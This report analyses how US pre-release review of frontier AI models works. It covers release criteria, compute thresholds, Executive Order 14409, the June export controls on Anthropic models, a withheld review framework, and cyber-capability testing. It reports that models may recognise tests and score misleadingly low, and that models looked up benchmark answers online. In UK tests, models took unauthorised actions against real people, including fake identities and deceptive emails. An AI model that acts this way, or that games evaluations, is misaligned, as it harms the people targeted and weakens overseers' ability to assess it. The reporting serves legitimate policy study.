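# Published release criteria for frontier AI models: what US government review would need to specify on cybersecurity and biological-weapons risk

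## What is a release criterion, and what parts does it need?

Release criteria for an AI model are conditions, set in advance, that the model must meet before its developer makes it available to outside users. Regulators in other industries have published such conditions for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI has no equivalent, and although the US government has examined the most capable models before release since June 2026, it has not published the criteria a model must meet or said whether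 any exist.

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Koessler and colleagues use the definition from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". An earlier version referred to "today's most advanced models"; without "today's", the frontier moves as models improve. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition, and some governments go by the amount of computation used to train a model.

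Pre-release review is government testing of such a model before outside users get it. Under US Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), developers may volunteer a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners, the organisations that get access before the general public.

Reviewers single out two kinds of misuse: attacks on computer systems and the making of biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' policies and lists both among the three dangers they most commonly cover. The third, AI that speeds up AI research, doesn't require an outside wrongdoer. Lack of skill is one of the things that holds back both cyberattackers and would-be makers of biological weapons, and a model can supply skill, as text or code, to many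 people at once.

Reviewers can check a cybersecurity criterion against real incidents, but for biological weapons they depend mostly on tests and expert judgement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies reporting that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. On biology, it reports that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Reviewers cannot simply refuse every capable model in either field, because a model that helps a criminal find a software flaw can also help the software's owner repair it, and one that helps design a toxin can also help design a medicine.

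### Trigger, threshold and pass criterion

Public debate about AI "thresholds" tends to confuse three things. A coverage trigger determines which models the government reviews. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs added safeguards or restrictions. A pass criterion is the condition that a reviewed model, with its safeguards, must meet before its developer releases it.

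Suppose a road authority orders every lorry over ten tonnes to stop for inspection, but does not specify the braking distance it requires or whether a lorry with weak brakes may drive on at reduced speed. The authority has set a coverage trigger but no pass criterion, so inspectors at two stations could treat identical lorries differently without breaking a rule.

Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified threshold of cyber ability, above which the Director of the National Security Agency designates a model as a "covered frontier model", and for government access to that model. It contains no condition for release. Exceeding the threshold only qualifies a model for review and doesn't show whether it should be released. The threshold is easy to mistake for a safety standard because it is itself a level of dangerous ability.

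A release criterion could set a maximum acceptable risk, as aviation does. Koessler and colleagues consider this approach for AI. A risk threshold might say, for example, that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They think risk is the right thing to care about and that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the threshold, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. A model may then be released if it is below the capability threshold, or if it is above the threshold and has adequate safeguards. Because that rule depends so heavily on the word "adequate", a usable pass criterion has to replace it with something a reviewer can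 check.

The most developed official template is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with EU law on general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers who sign it define measurable capability tiers for each main risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They add a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail, and they proceed only if they find the remaining risk acceptable. This has the structure of a pass criterion, but each developer sets the values, so two companies can both comply while holding similar models to different standards.

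### Training compute as a trigger

The triggers now in law are mostly based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI processor, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take roughly ten thousand such chips a year, and 10^25 would take about a thousand.

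Both numbers have become regulatory thresholds. American proposals have mostly used 10^26, as does California's SB 53 (2025). The EU uses 10^25. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission text, current to July 2026), regulators presume that a model above that threshold has "high impact capabilities", and they may also designate a model on other evidence.

A major advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, having already chosen the size of the model and the quantity of data and booked the chips. Developers can run capability tests only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers can verify the compute figure without learning trade secrets, and that it rises with cost, so a compute threshold exempts small firms. California's SB 53 requires state officials to consider similar qualities when they recommend changes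 to the definition of a frontier model: whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test for coverage is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

Compute is a poor measure of danger. Developers learn to get the same capability from fewer operations, so models trained at a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time. Work done after the main training run also changes what a model can do while using little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and Bengio and colleagues report that progress increasingly comes from this stage.

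Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model can also gain ability after training by spending more computation on each answer, for instance by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with this extra computation, which would put the model below both the EU and US thresholds. The training total also doesn't show what the model was trained on, so a developer who filters hazardous biology out of the training data can report the same number as one who leaves it in.

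Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still placed 10^26 above the frontier, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, a 2025 model, took 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 77 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, and 24 above 10^26. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter had assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that 10^25 might soon no longer distinguish the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026), of the news service MLex, reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

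How much this matters depends on what the compute threshold is used for. Hooker, whose critique Ansari summarises, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable and that risk does not rise steadily with compute. Heim and Koessler reply that such critics misunderstand the threshold's purpose, which is to select models for closer scrutiny and leave the choice of safeguards to later tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". That seems right, but while flagging a harmless model wastes some testers' time, a dangerous model below the threshold gets no closer scrutiny at all. A compute threshold therefore needs to be paired with a second trigger for review, based on evidence of what a model can do.

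### The parts of a complete criterion

A complete standard must specify eight things: the harm and the actor it concerns, the coverage trigger, the ability measured, the baseline for comparison, the evidence required, the safeguards required above the threshold, the possible outcomes, and the time limit. A fictional model called Tern, with a fictional developer and test results, illustrates what happens when one of these is left blank.

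**Harm and actor.** SB 53 quantifies the harm as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The actor matters as much as the harm. In the policies that METR compared, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns novices who make known threats, and its "Critical" threshold includes experts who develop new ones. Anthropic had one level for people with basic technical training and a higher one for state weapons programmes of moderate means. If Tern helped beginners a good deal and trained scientists hardly at all, a reviewer worried about hostile states would see little reason to hold it back, but one worried about a lone amateur would see a serious problem in the same test results.

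**Coverage trigger.** Tern's developer used 8 × 10^25 operations in the main training run and another 3 × 10^25 in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves through feedback on its own attempts). California counts both, so Tern's total is 1.1 × 10^26 and it is covered. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because later training usually used about 1 per cent as many operations when they wrote. By their method, Tern falls below a 10^26 trigger. When developers do not disclose their figures, Epoch AI often estimates them from benchmark scores, but in its own checks those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an outsider could not tell from Tern's performance whether it meets the trigger.

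**Ability measured.** In ten practice attacks on a test network, Tern completes two on its own and seven with a skilled operator steering it. The standard has to specify which result counts. SB 53's cyber clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, which suggests counting the two unaided successes. METR describes the danger in company policies as models that help attackers "automate or enhance" cyberattacks, and "enhance" includes the seven assisted successes. The standard also has to specify how many successes are too many. Several company policies refer to "meaningful" or "significant" help instead of giving a number, and reviewers can disagree indefinitely about what those words mean.

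**Comparison baseline.** Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available tools, so its size depends on which tools are in the comparison. Suppose 40 of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a laboratory task with Tern, 38 with AI models already on the market, and 25 with only a search engine. Tern's uplift is 15 percentage points over the search engine and 2 over the existing models. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, uses "tools available in 2021" as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. Both baselines would give an uplift near 15 points.

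If reviewers compare each model only with its predecessors, a long series of small steps can add up to a large increase in danger that does not show up in any single review. But if they keep using the old baseline, they may go on restricting new models for an ability that attackers can already get elsewhere, which protects nobody. A standard could require both comparisons, but it would still have to specify which one determines whether a model can be released.

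**Evidence required.** The developer's testers, with three days and ordinary tools, got Tern to complete two of the ten practice attacks unaided. Government testers, with three weeks and purpose-built software, got it to complete five. The difference is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. If a standard doesn't specify it, each side can rely on its own number. The EU Code lists weak elicitation among the reasons for a safety margin. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a low score may be misleading even after diligent elicitation. The standard also needs to set the number of trials, since ten is very few.

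**Safeguards required above the threshold.** Suppose the reviewers now agree that Tern is above the threshold. Its filters stop 97 of every 100 attempts by hired testers to extract forbidden help. The EU Code says safeguards should be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and reviewers could disagree about whether 97 per cent is sufficient. One could point out that a determined user will keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would give about a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. Another could object that the developer would have closed the account long before the fiftieth attempt. They disagree about whether to assess the filter by itself or together with monitoring and bans. If Tern's developer meant to publish the model's parameters for anyone to download, neither assessment would be of much use, because users could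 run the model without the filter.

**Possible outcomes.** A release criterion needs more outcomes than "yes" and "no". With only those two, a reviewer willing to let hospitals and electricity companies use Tern has to approve it for everyone or no one. De Mooy proposes a closed list: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority, each with written reasons. The list must be closed so that officials can't invent an outcome for a particular company. The criterion must also state when each outcome applies. Otherwise, reviewers might agree on every fact about Tern and still split between a limited release and a delay.

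**Time limit.** On day 30, Tern's trial with novices is half finished. One reviewer would read the expired deadline as clearance, and the other would read the unfinished trial as a failure to pass. De Mooy would have the model released then unless the government invokes a legal power to stop it, but notes that nothing yet defines when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens on expiry. If release is the default, slow testing puts the public at risk, and a developer has some reason to hand over access late. If the default is to hold the model back, slow testing delays the developer, and officials can block a model by doing nothing. Under Executive Order 14409, the 30 days are a limit on access before a planned release to trusted partners, and no consequence follows when they run out.

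## What does the US government review now, and what is known of its criteria?

The US government examines unreleased models under two arrangements. Several developers have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since August 2026, developers can also use the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. In June 2026, officials restricted models from two companies without any published procedure. The government has not published a pass criterion for either arrangement or for the June restrictions. Outsiders have to infer the criteria from the text of the order, how the government handled particular models, accounts from people briefed at the White House, and an index of documents the government withheld.

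### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not provide for public disclosure of the tests and did not cover the other frontier companies. By late May 2026, five developers had agreements, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a site that follows AI regulation, and CAISI had reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations. In May the government also announced that it would evaluate leading models before public release, and NIST announced a new multi-agency task force. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls this a sharp reversal of the White House's earlier hands-off policy.

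CAISI's work covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, so its agreements are the only publicly known channel through which the government tests unreleased models for help with biological weapons. These agreements provide little basis for deciding whether to release a model. CAISI can examine the model and the developer may fix what it finds, but the Congressional Research Service describes only a right of access. Agreeing to hand over a model does not commit the developer to wait for the result before release, or establish which result would count as a failure.

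Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security. The account comes from *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, a page on the minor financial site Value The Markets, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the way Cairncross's office later handled the framework. If the account is right, the public can no longer learn from CAISI which tests it ran on a new model or how the model scored, and independent researchers can't check whether the tests were sound.

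### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Officials considered a stronger system before settling on a voluntary one. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the White House was weighing a formal federal role in vetting all new models. Some officials preferred a weaker system in which the government would see models first but could not block them. Tech Jacks Solutions describes an early draft with a mandatory 90-day review, which the White House pulled on 21 May. The final order, which the president signed on 2 June, follows the weaker system.

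A legal analysis on Mondaq attributes the administration's change of course to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. This is probably why cyber capability is the only dangerous ability the order names.

Section 3 of the White House order, which covers the review of frontier models, gave officials 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and must consult the director of NIST, among other officials. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI has the most experience of testing models under agreements with developers.

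Under Section 3(a), officials must build a classified benchmarking process to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director and others before designating one. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide how much detail to give. A developer could learn that its model is covered without learning which tasks put it over the threshold, or by how much.

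The NSA and the other security agencies are part of the government reviewing these models, and they are also prospective customers for them. Three days after signing the order, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to a Congressional Research Service summary. Nothing suggests that this interest has distorted a designation.

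Under Section 3(b), the framework must let developers ask whether a model still under development would be covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose trusted partners. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government counts as the first trusted partner, so a model would go to the government, then to selected organisations, and then to the public.

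The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last, so a model could spend 30 days with the government and then several months with partners. Press accounts often shorten this to 30 days before public release, which leaves out the partner stage. The stated purpose of that stage is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that should get access where appropriate. The idea is to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

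Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so the order neither creates nor removes any power to block a release. Section 5 also rules out any enforceable right against the government, so a developer that thinks its review went badly can't sue under the order.

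Section 3 does not specify a pass criterion, what officials should look for once they have the model, or what a developer should do if officials object.

The section does not mention biology either, and the order defines a covered frontier model by cyber capability alone. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping novices handle pathogens would not be covered, so the 30-day access and the selection of trusted partners would not apply to it. Officials could still test it under a CAISI agreement if its developer had one.

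The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers may decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as the benchmark. Good cyber testing takes skilled people, so too little money could weaken the review as much as a badly chosen threshold.

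### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign national, inside or outside the US. It used national security export controls, not the order, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

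The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a brief in the records suit described below. The brief is a litigant's account, and for these events it cites a Lawfare article and a complaint that another company, Legion LegalTech, filed against the US government. If the figure is right, it helps explain why a rule about foreigners also shut out Americans, since a company can hardly establish the nationality of all its users in that time. The brief adds that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had never before used this authority to control access to a model.

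MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's later explanation that the government issued the directive because it had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By this account, the immediate problem was a weakness in the safeguards rather than a new measurement of the model's capabilities. The explanation comes from the company under restriction and does not address why the directive also covered Mythos 5.

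Officials first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners, whom neither side named. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls on both models after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic announced the same day that it would begin restoring access on 1 July, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. It planned to bring Fable 5 back gradually and said the government had cleared Mythos 5 for release to US organisations.

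These events give the best evidence so far of what officials care about. Officials evidently treat strong safeguards as a condition for keeping a capable model on the market, and they will accept a repair. But the public does not know how strong the repaired safeguards had to be. Almost any filter fails sometimes, so if one bypass were enough to disqualify a model, few would qualify. Officials may have judged that the bypass was too easy, worked too reliably, or opened up abilities they considered especially dangerous. Another developer would need to know which of these mattered to avoid the same result.

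The choice of legal instrument also affected who lost access. A restriction on foreign nationals addresses the risk that a foreign state or criminal group gets the model. On its face, it doesn't stop a criminal who is a US citizen, and it excludes a foreign engineer who defends an American hospital's network. A standard written for this purpose would probably sort users by their intended use and how well the developer has vetted them.

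### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted partners, at the government's request. Protect Democracy's brief notes that no public order accompanied the request, so officials did not have to state a legal ground or a finding about the model. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's public release on 9 July.

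Anthropic named a trigger for the controls and added safeguards before they ended. There is no comparable public account of what worried officials about GPT-5.6 or what satisfied them. They may have found a problem that OpenAI fixed, in which case other developers could learn something about the pass criterion from the fix. Or they may only have wanted defenders to have the model two weeks before everyone else, which would mean that it had already met the criterion.

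Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and Forlini mentions no restriction on it. Across the three companies, officials had used or accepted at least three outcomes by the end of July: general release after government access, release to trusted partners only, and withdrawal. The public does not know the rule that connects a test result to one of these outcomes, and inferring it from so few cases, with so little known about each, would be guesswork.

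### The framework completed in August

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official told the press the voluntary framework outlined in the June 2nd executive order was complete, which met the order's deadline. The official would not describe the framework's contents, identify who had seen it or say when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had earlier submitted joint edits to a draft from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Three companies likely to be reviewed therefore helped shape the terms of the review. Their involvement may have made the framework more workable, but nobody outside the industry had a comparable chance to comment.

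On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group at the White House. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Uninvited companies learned about it from the news.

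Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites. They said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source (the developer does not release its parameters), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. They also said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and Nolan's source agreed.

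This definition does not quite match the order, which bases coverage on a classified cyber threshold. The benchmark may define the terms, in which case officials know what they cover but most developers do not. Or officials may decide model by model. In practice, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, which the order's provision on early consultation allows. That may work for a company that already talks to the White House every week. A smaller company would have to plan a launch without knowing whether a review might delay it, although Axios' sources thought that many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework.

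Under the process Axios' sources described, a model would spend the 30 days in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limited access for employees. Nolan reads the limit on employees as a restriction on the developer's own staff, and notes that governance proposals have often overlooked companies' internal use of their own unreleased models. Several officials from different parts of the administration would carry out the review, but nobody has reported how they would settle a disagreement.

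Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The evidence would be more relevant because testers would see the model with the safeguards that the public would meet. However, developers would learn of serious problems when they have the least time to act on them. If a flaw takes six weeks to repair, a model submitted 30 days before its launch date will either launch late or launch with the flaw.

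These accounts describe a coverage trigger, a time limit and rules for keeping the model secure. They do not mention a baseline, a required amount of testing, a standard for safeguards or a list of outcomes, which are among the eight parts of a complete standard set out earlier. The document may still contain some of these, since people recalling a briefing tend to mention what affects their own company, and a short framework could refer to classified material for the rest. But attendees complained that the main terms lack definitions, which is some evidence that the document does not set a detailed standard.

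It is similarly unclear whether the review covers biological weapons. "National security risks" is broad enough to include them, and officials could treat a biological finding as a reason to act. But the framework rests on an order whose benchmark measures only cyber capability, and none of the published accounts of the framework mentions biology. As far as the public record shows, neither document specifies what help with pathogens would delay a model's release in the US.

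#### Open models

The framework exempts open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Axios and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) both reported the exemption. According to Axios' sources, the text states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

A practical argument for this is that many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to submit anything to the US government. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, calls the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Axios lists other options that officials have considered for these models, including trade restrictions on Chinese developers, liability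 for American companies that host the models, and an official advisory against using them.

The argument is weaker for open models made in the US, whose developers could cooperate as easily as OpenAI does. In terms of risk, the exemption is backwards, because capable open models have the strongest case for examination before release. The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

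Developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It spares them a delay, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could boost Chinese open-source companies. Nolan found that some companies working on open models feared it would hurt them, because customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. These companies were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

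#### Trusted partners and other governments

The White House has not named the trusted partners. Axios' sources did not know whether any foreign government would qualify. That question matters most to the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute also tests leading American models. Nolan reports that in July the institute ran cyber evaluations of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, giving the models internet access and turning off some safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails.

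Washington has reportedly asked that US agencies test new models before the British institute does. The order does not cover this. It would allow a foreign government to be a trusted partner but doesn't require it, and a partner's access begins only after the US government's turn. If American reviewers used their full 30 days and the developer launched soon after, the institute would have little time to find and report flaws before launch, while the developer could still fix them easily. The public could also learn less about test results, since the institute disclosed the July results and CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its own.

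### The refusal to publish and the records suit

The order classifies the benchmarking process, but it does not classify the framework or require anyone to publish it. When Axios asked about publication in early August, the White House official said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, but did not claim that the framework was secret. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unreleased. Later that month more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it, in a letter that Semafor obtained.

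On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates and campaigns against what it regards as authoritarian government, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It made parallel requests about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government announced in July under a different section of the order. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, according to its own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

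By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. That month the government and Protect Democracy reached an agreement on documents, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce the key documents on 30 October.

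The refusal came with an index describing each withheld record, and the index is more informative than the 132 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but it links to the letter.

| Withheld record | Date | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act; internal deliberation and legal privilege |
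| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | National security; the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act; confidential commercial information |

The framework is seven pages long, and the order requires it to include terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and the security of the models. That leaves little room for a full set of thresholds, tests and safeguards for even one kind of risk. If officials have a detailed pass criterion, it is probably in a separate document.

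The earliest of the 28 messages dates from five weeks before the framework was complete, one day before OpenAI's limited release and while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. Officials were therefore clearing partners for particular models before the document meant to govern those decisions was final. They were still doing so in mid-September, so the practice outlasted the summer's two disputes. The summary does not include how many models the messages concern or how many partners officials turned down.

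In justifying its decision to withhold the messages, the government describes the partners as "derived from confidential customer lists" that went to the National Cyber Director's office. Apparently a developer submits its customers' names and officials clear some or all of them. A hospital or power company that was not already a customer might then have no way onto the list, however much it needed the time to repair its systems. To meet the order's stated aim of protecting critical infrastructure, the government would need a way to include organizations based on need.

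The index contains no test reports, decisions or scoring rules, but Protect Democracy had not asked for them. The narrowed request covered the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the trusted partners and the legal authority. The NSA could therefore have a written pass criterion in its files that neither the request nor the index would have revealed.

The government's grounds for withholding the framework have changed since the summer. In August its official described the framework as unclassified. In October the government withheld it under the exemption for national security information, which protects classified material, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Officials may have classified the document in the meantime, or the August remark may have been imprecise. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those grounds when it published its account on 6 November.

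### Voluntary review or licensing in practice?

The administration describes the whole arrangement as voluntary cooperation. The order's ban on licensing supports that description, as does a statement quoted by PBS: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". According to the same statement, such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach as a step in the right direction, but he worried that the order is vague about how the NSA's director will choose models for scrutiny.

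Critics say that developers can't really refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Nolan that officials were creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Allen, from a different political direction, makes a similar charge that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress. Allen also argues that the administration has retaliated against an AI company for limiting the use of its technology, so others have reason to fear refusing. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

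The events of June partly support the critics. The restriction on Anthropic was compulsory, regardless of how the order describes its own procedures. OpenAI accepted limits on its next release two weeks after a competitor lost two products within hours, which very likely influenced its decision. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects the industry's compliance with the order.

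But the government imposed the controls on Anthropic under older legal powers, after a specific report about safeguards on a model already in use. The controls show that the government can stop a model, but not that every developer needs permission to launch one. Developers of open models don't need permission, and Google's account of 3.5 Flash Cyber contains no sign of a restriction. A better test would be how the government responded to a developer that declined the review and released a covered model, but none of the summer's cases involved this.

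The system also differs from a licence, whose holder has met known conditions and can usually rely on that afterwards. Under the order, a company can hand over its model, wait 30 days, accept the government's choice of partners and launch, and the Commerce Department could still impose export controls the next day. The company would have no published criterion it could use to show that its model had passed.

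## What should a standard for cyber-offence capability measure?

Executive Order 14409 sets its threshold by a model's cyber capability, which covers several abilities. To break into an organisation, an attacker usually needs a flaw in its software, a program that uses the flaw (an exploit), and a route from the first computer to the ones they are targeting. A standard could measure whether a model finds previously unknown flaws (zero-days), turns flaws into working exploits, or carries an intrusion through a whole network unaided. It could also measure how much of this an unskilled person could do with the model's help.

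A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models that led the administration to begin its reviews. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models. A standard based only on crashes would have missed most of the change between them. Mythos Preview caused a few times as many crashes as Opus 4.6 in a large collection of open-source programs, but it wrote 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser where Opus 4.6 had written two.

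### Set problems and known flaws

The simplest tests are set problems such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a short piece of text in a deliberately weak system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A computer can mark the answers, so testers can run many problems with little effort and compare models released years apart. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level problems. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

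Each problem tests a single skill, and the answers to public problems tend to end up on the internet. CAISI examined records of models attempting the 40 problems in Cybench, a public set, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had got the answer online.

Models also outgrow the test problems. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Britain's AI Security Institute had this difficulty with its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models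 was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost five doublings, or about 23 months. Yet within a year Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks rated at eight hours or more, every time.

The institute has few timed human attempts at those six tasks, so their lengths are uncertain, and it has no harder tasks to show where Mythos Preview begins to fail. A time horizon would make a reasonable threshold because it has a unit and a stated success rate, but it only works if the test includes tasks well above the threshold. The standard would also have to set how much computation the model may use on each task. The institute capped this at 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) to keep results comparable, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do.

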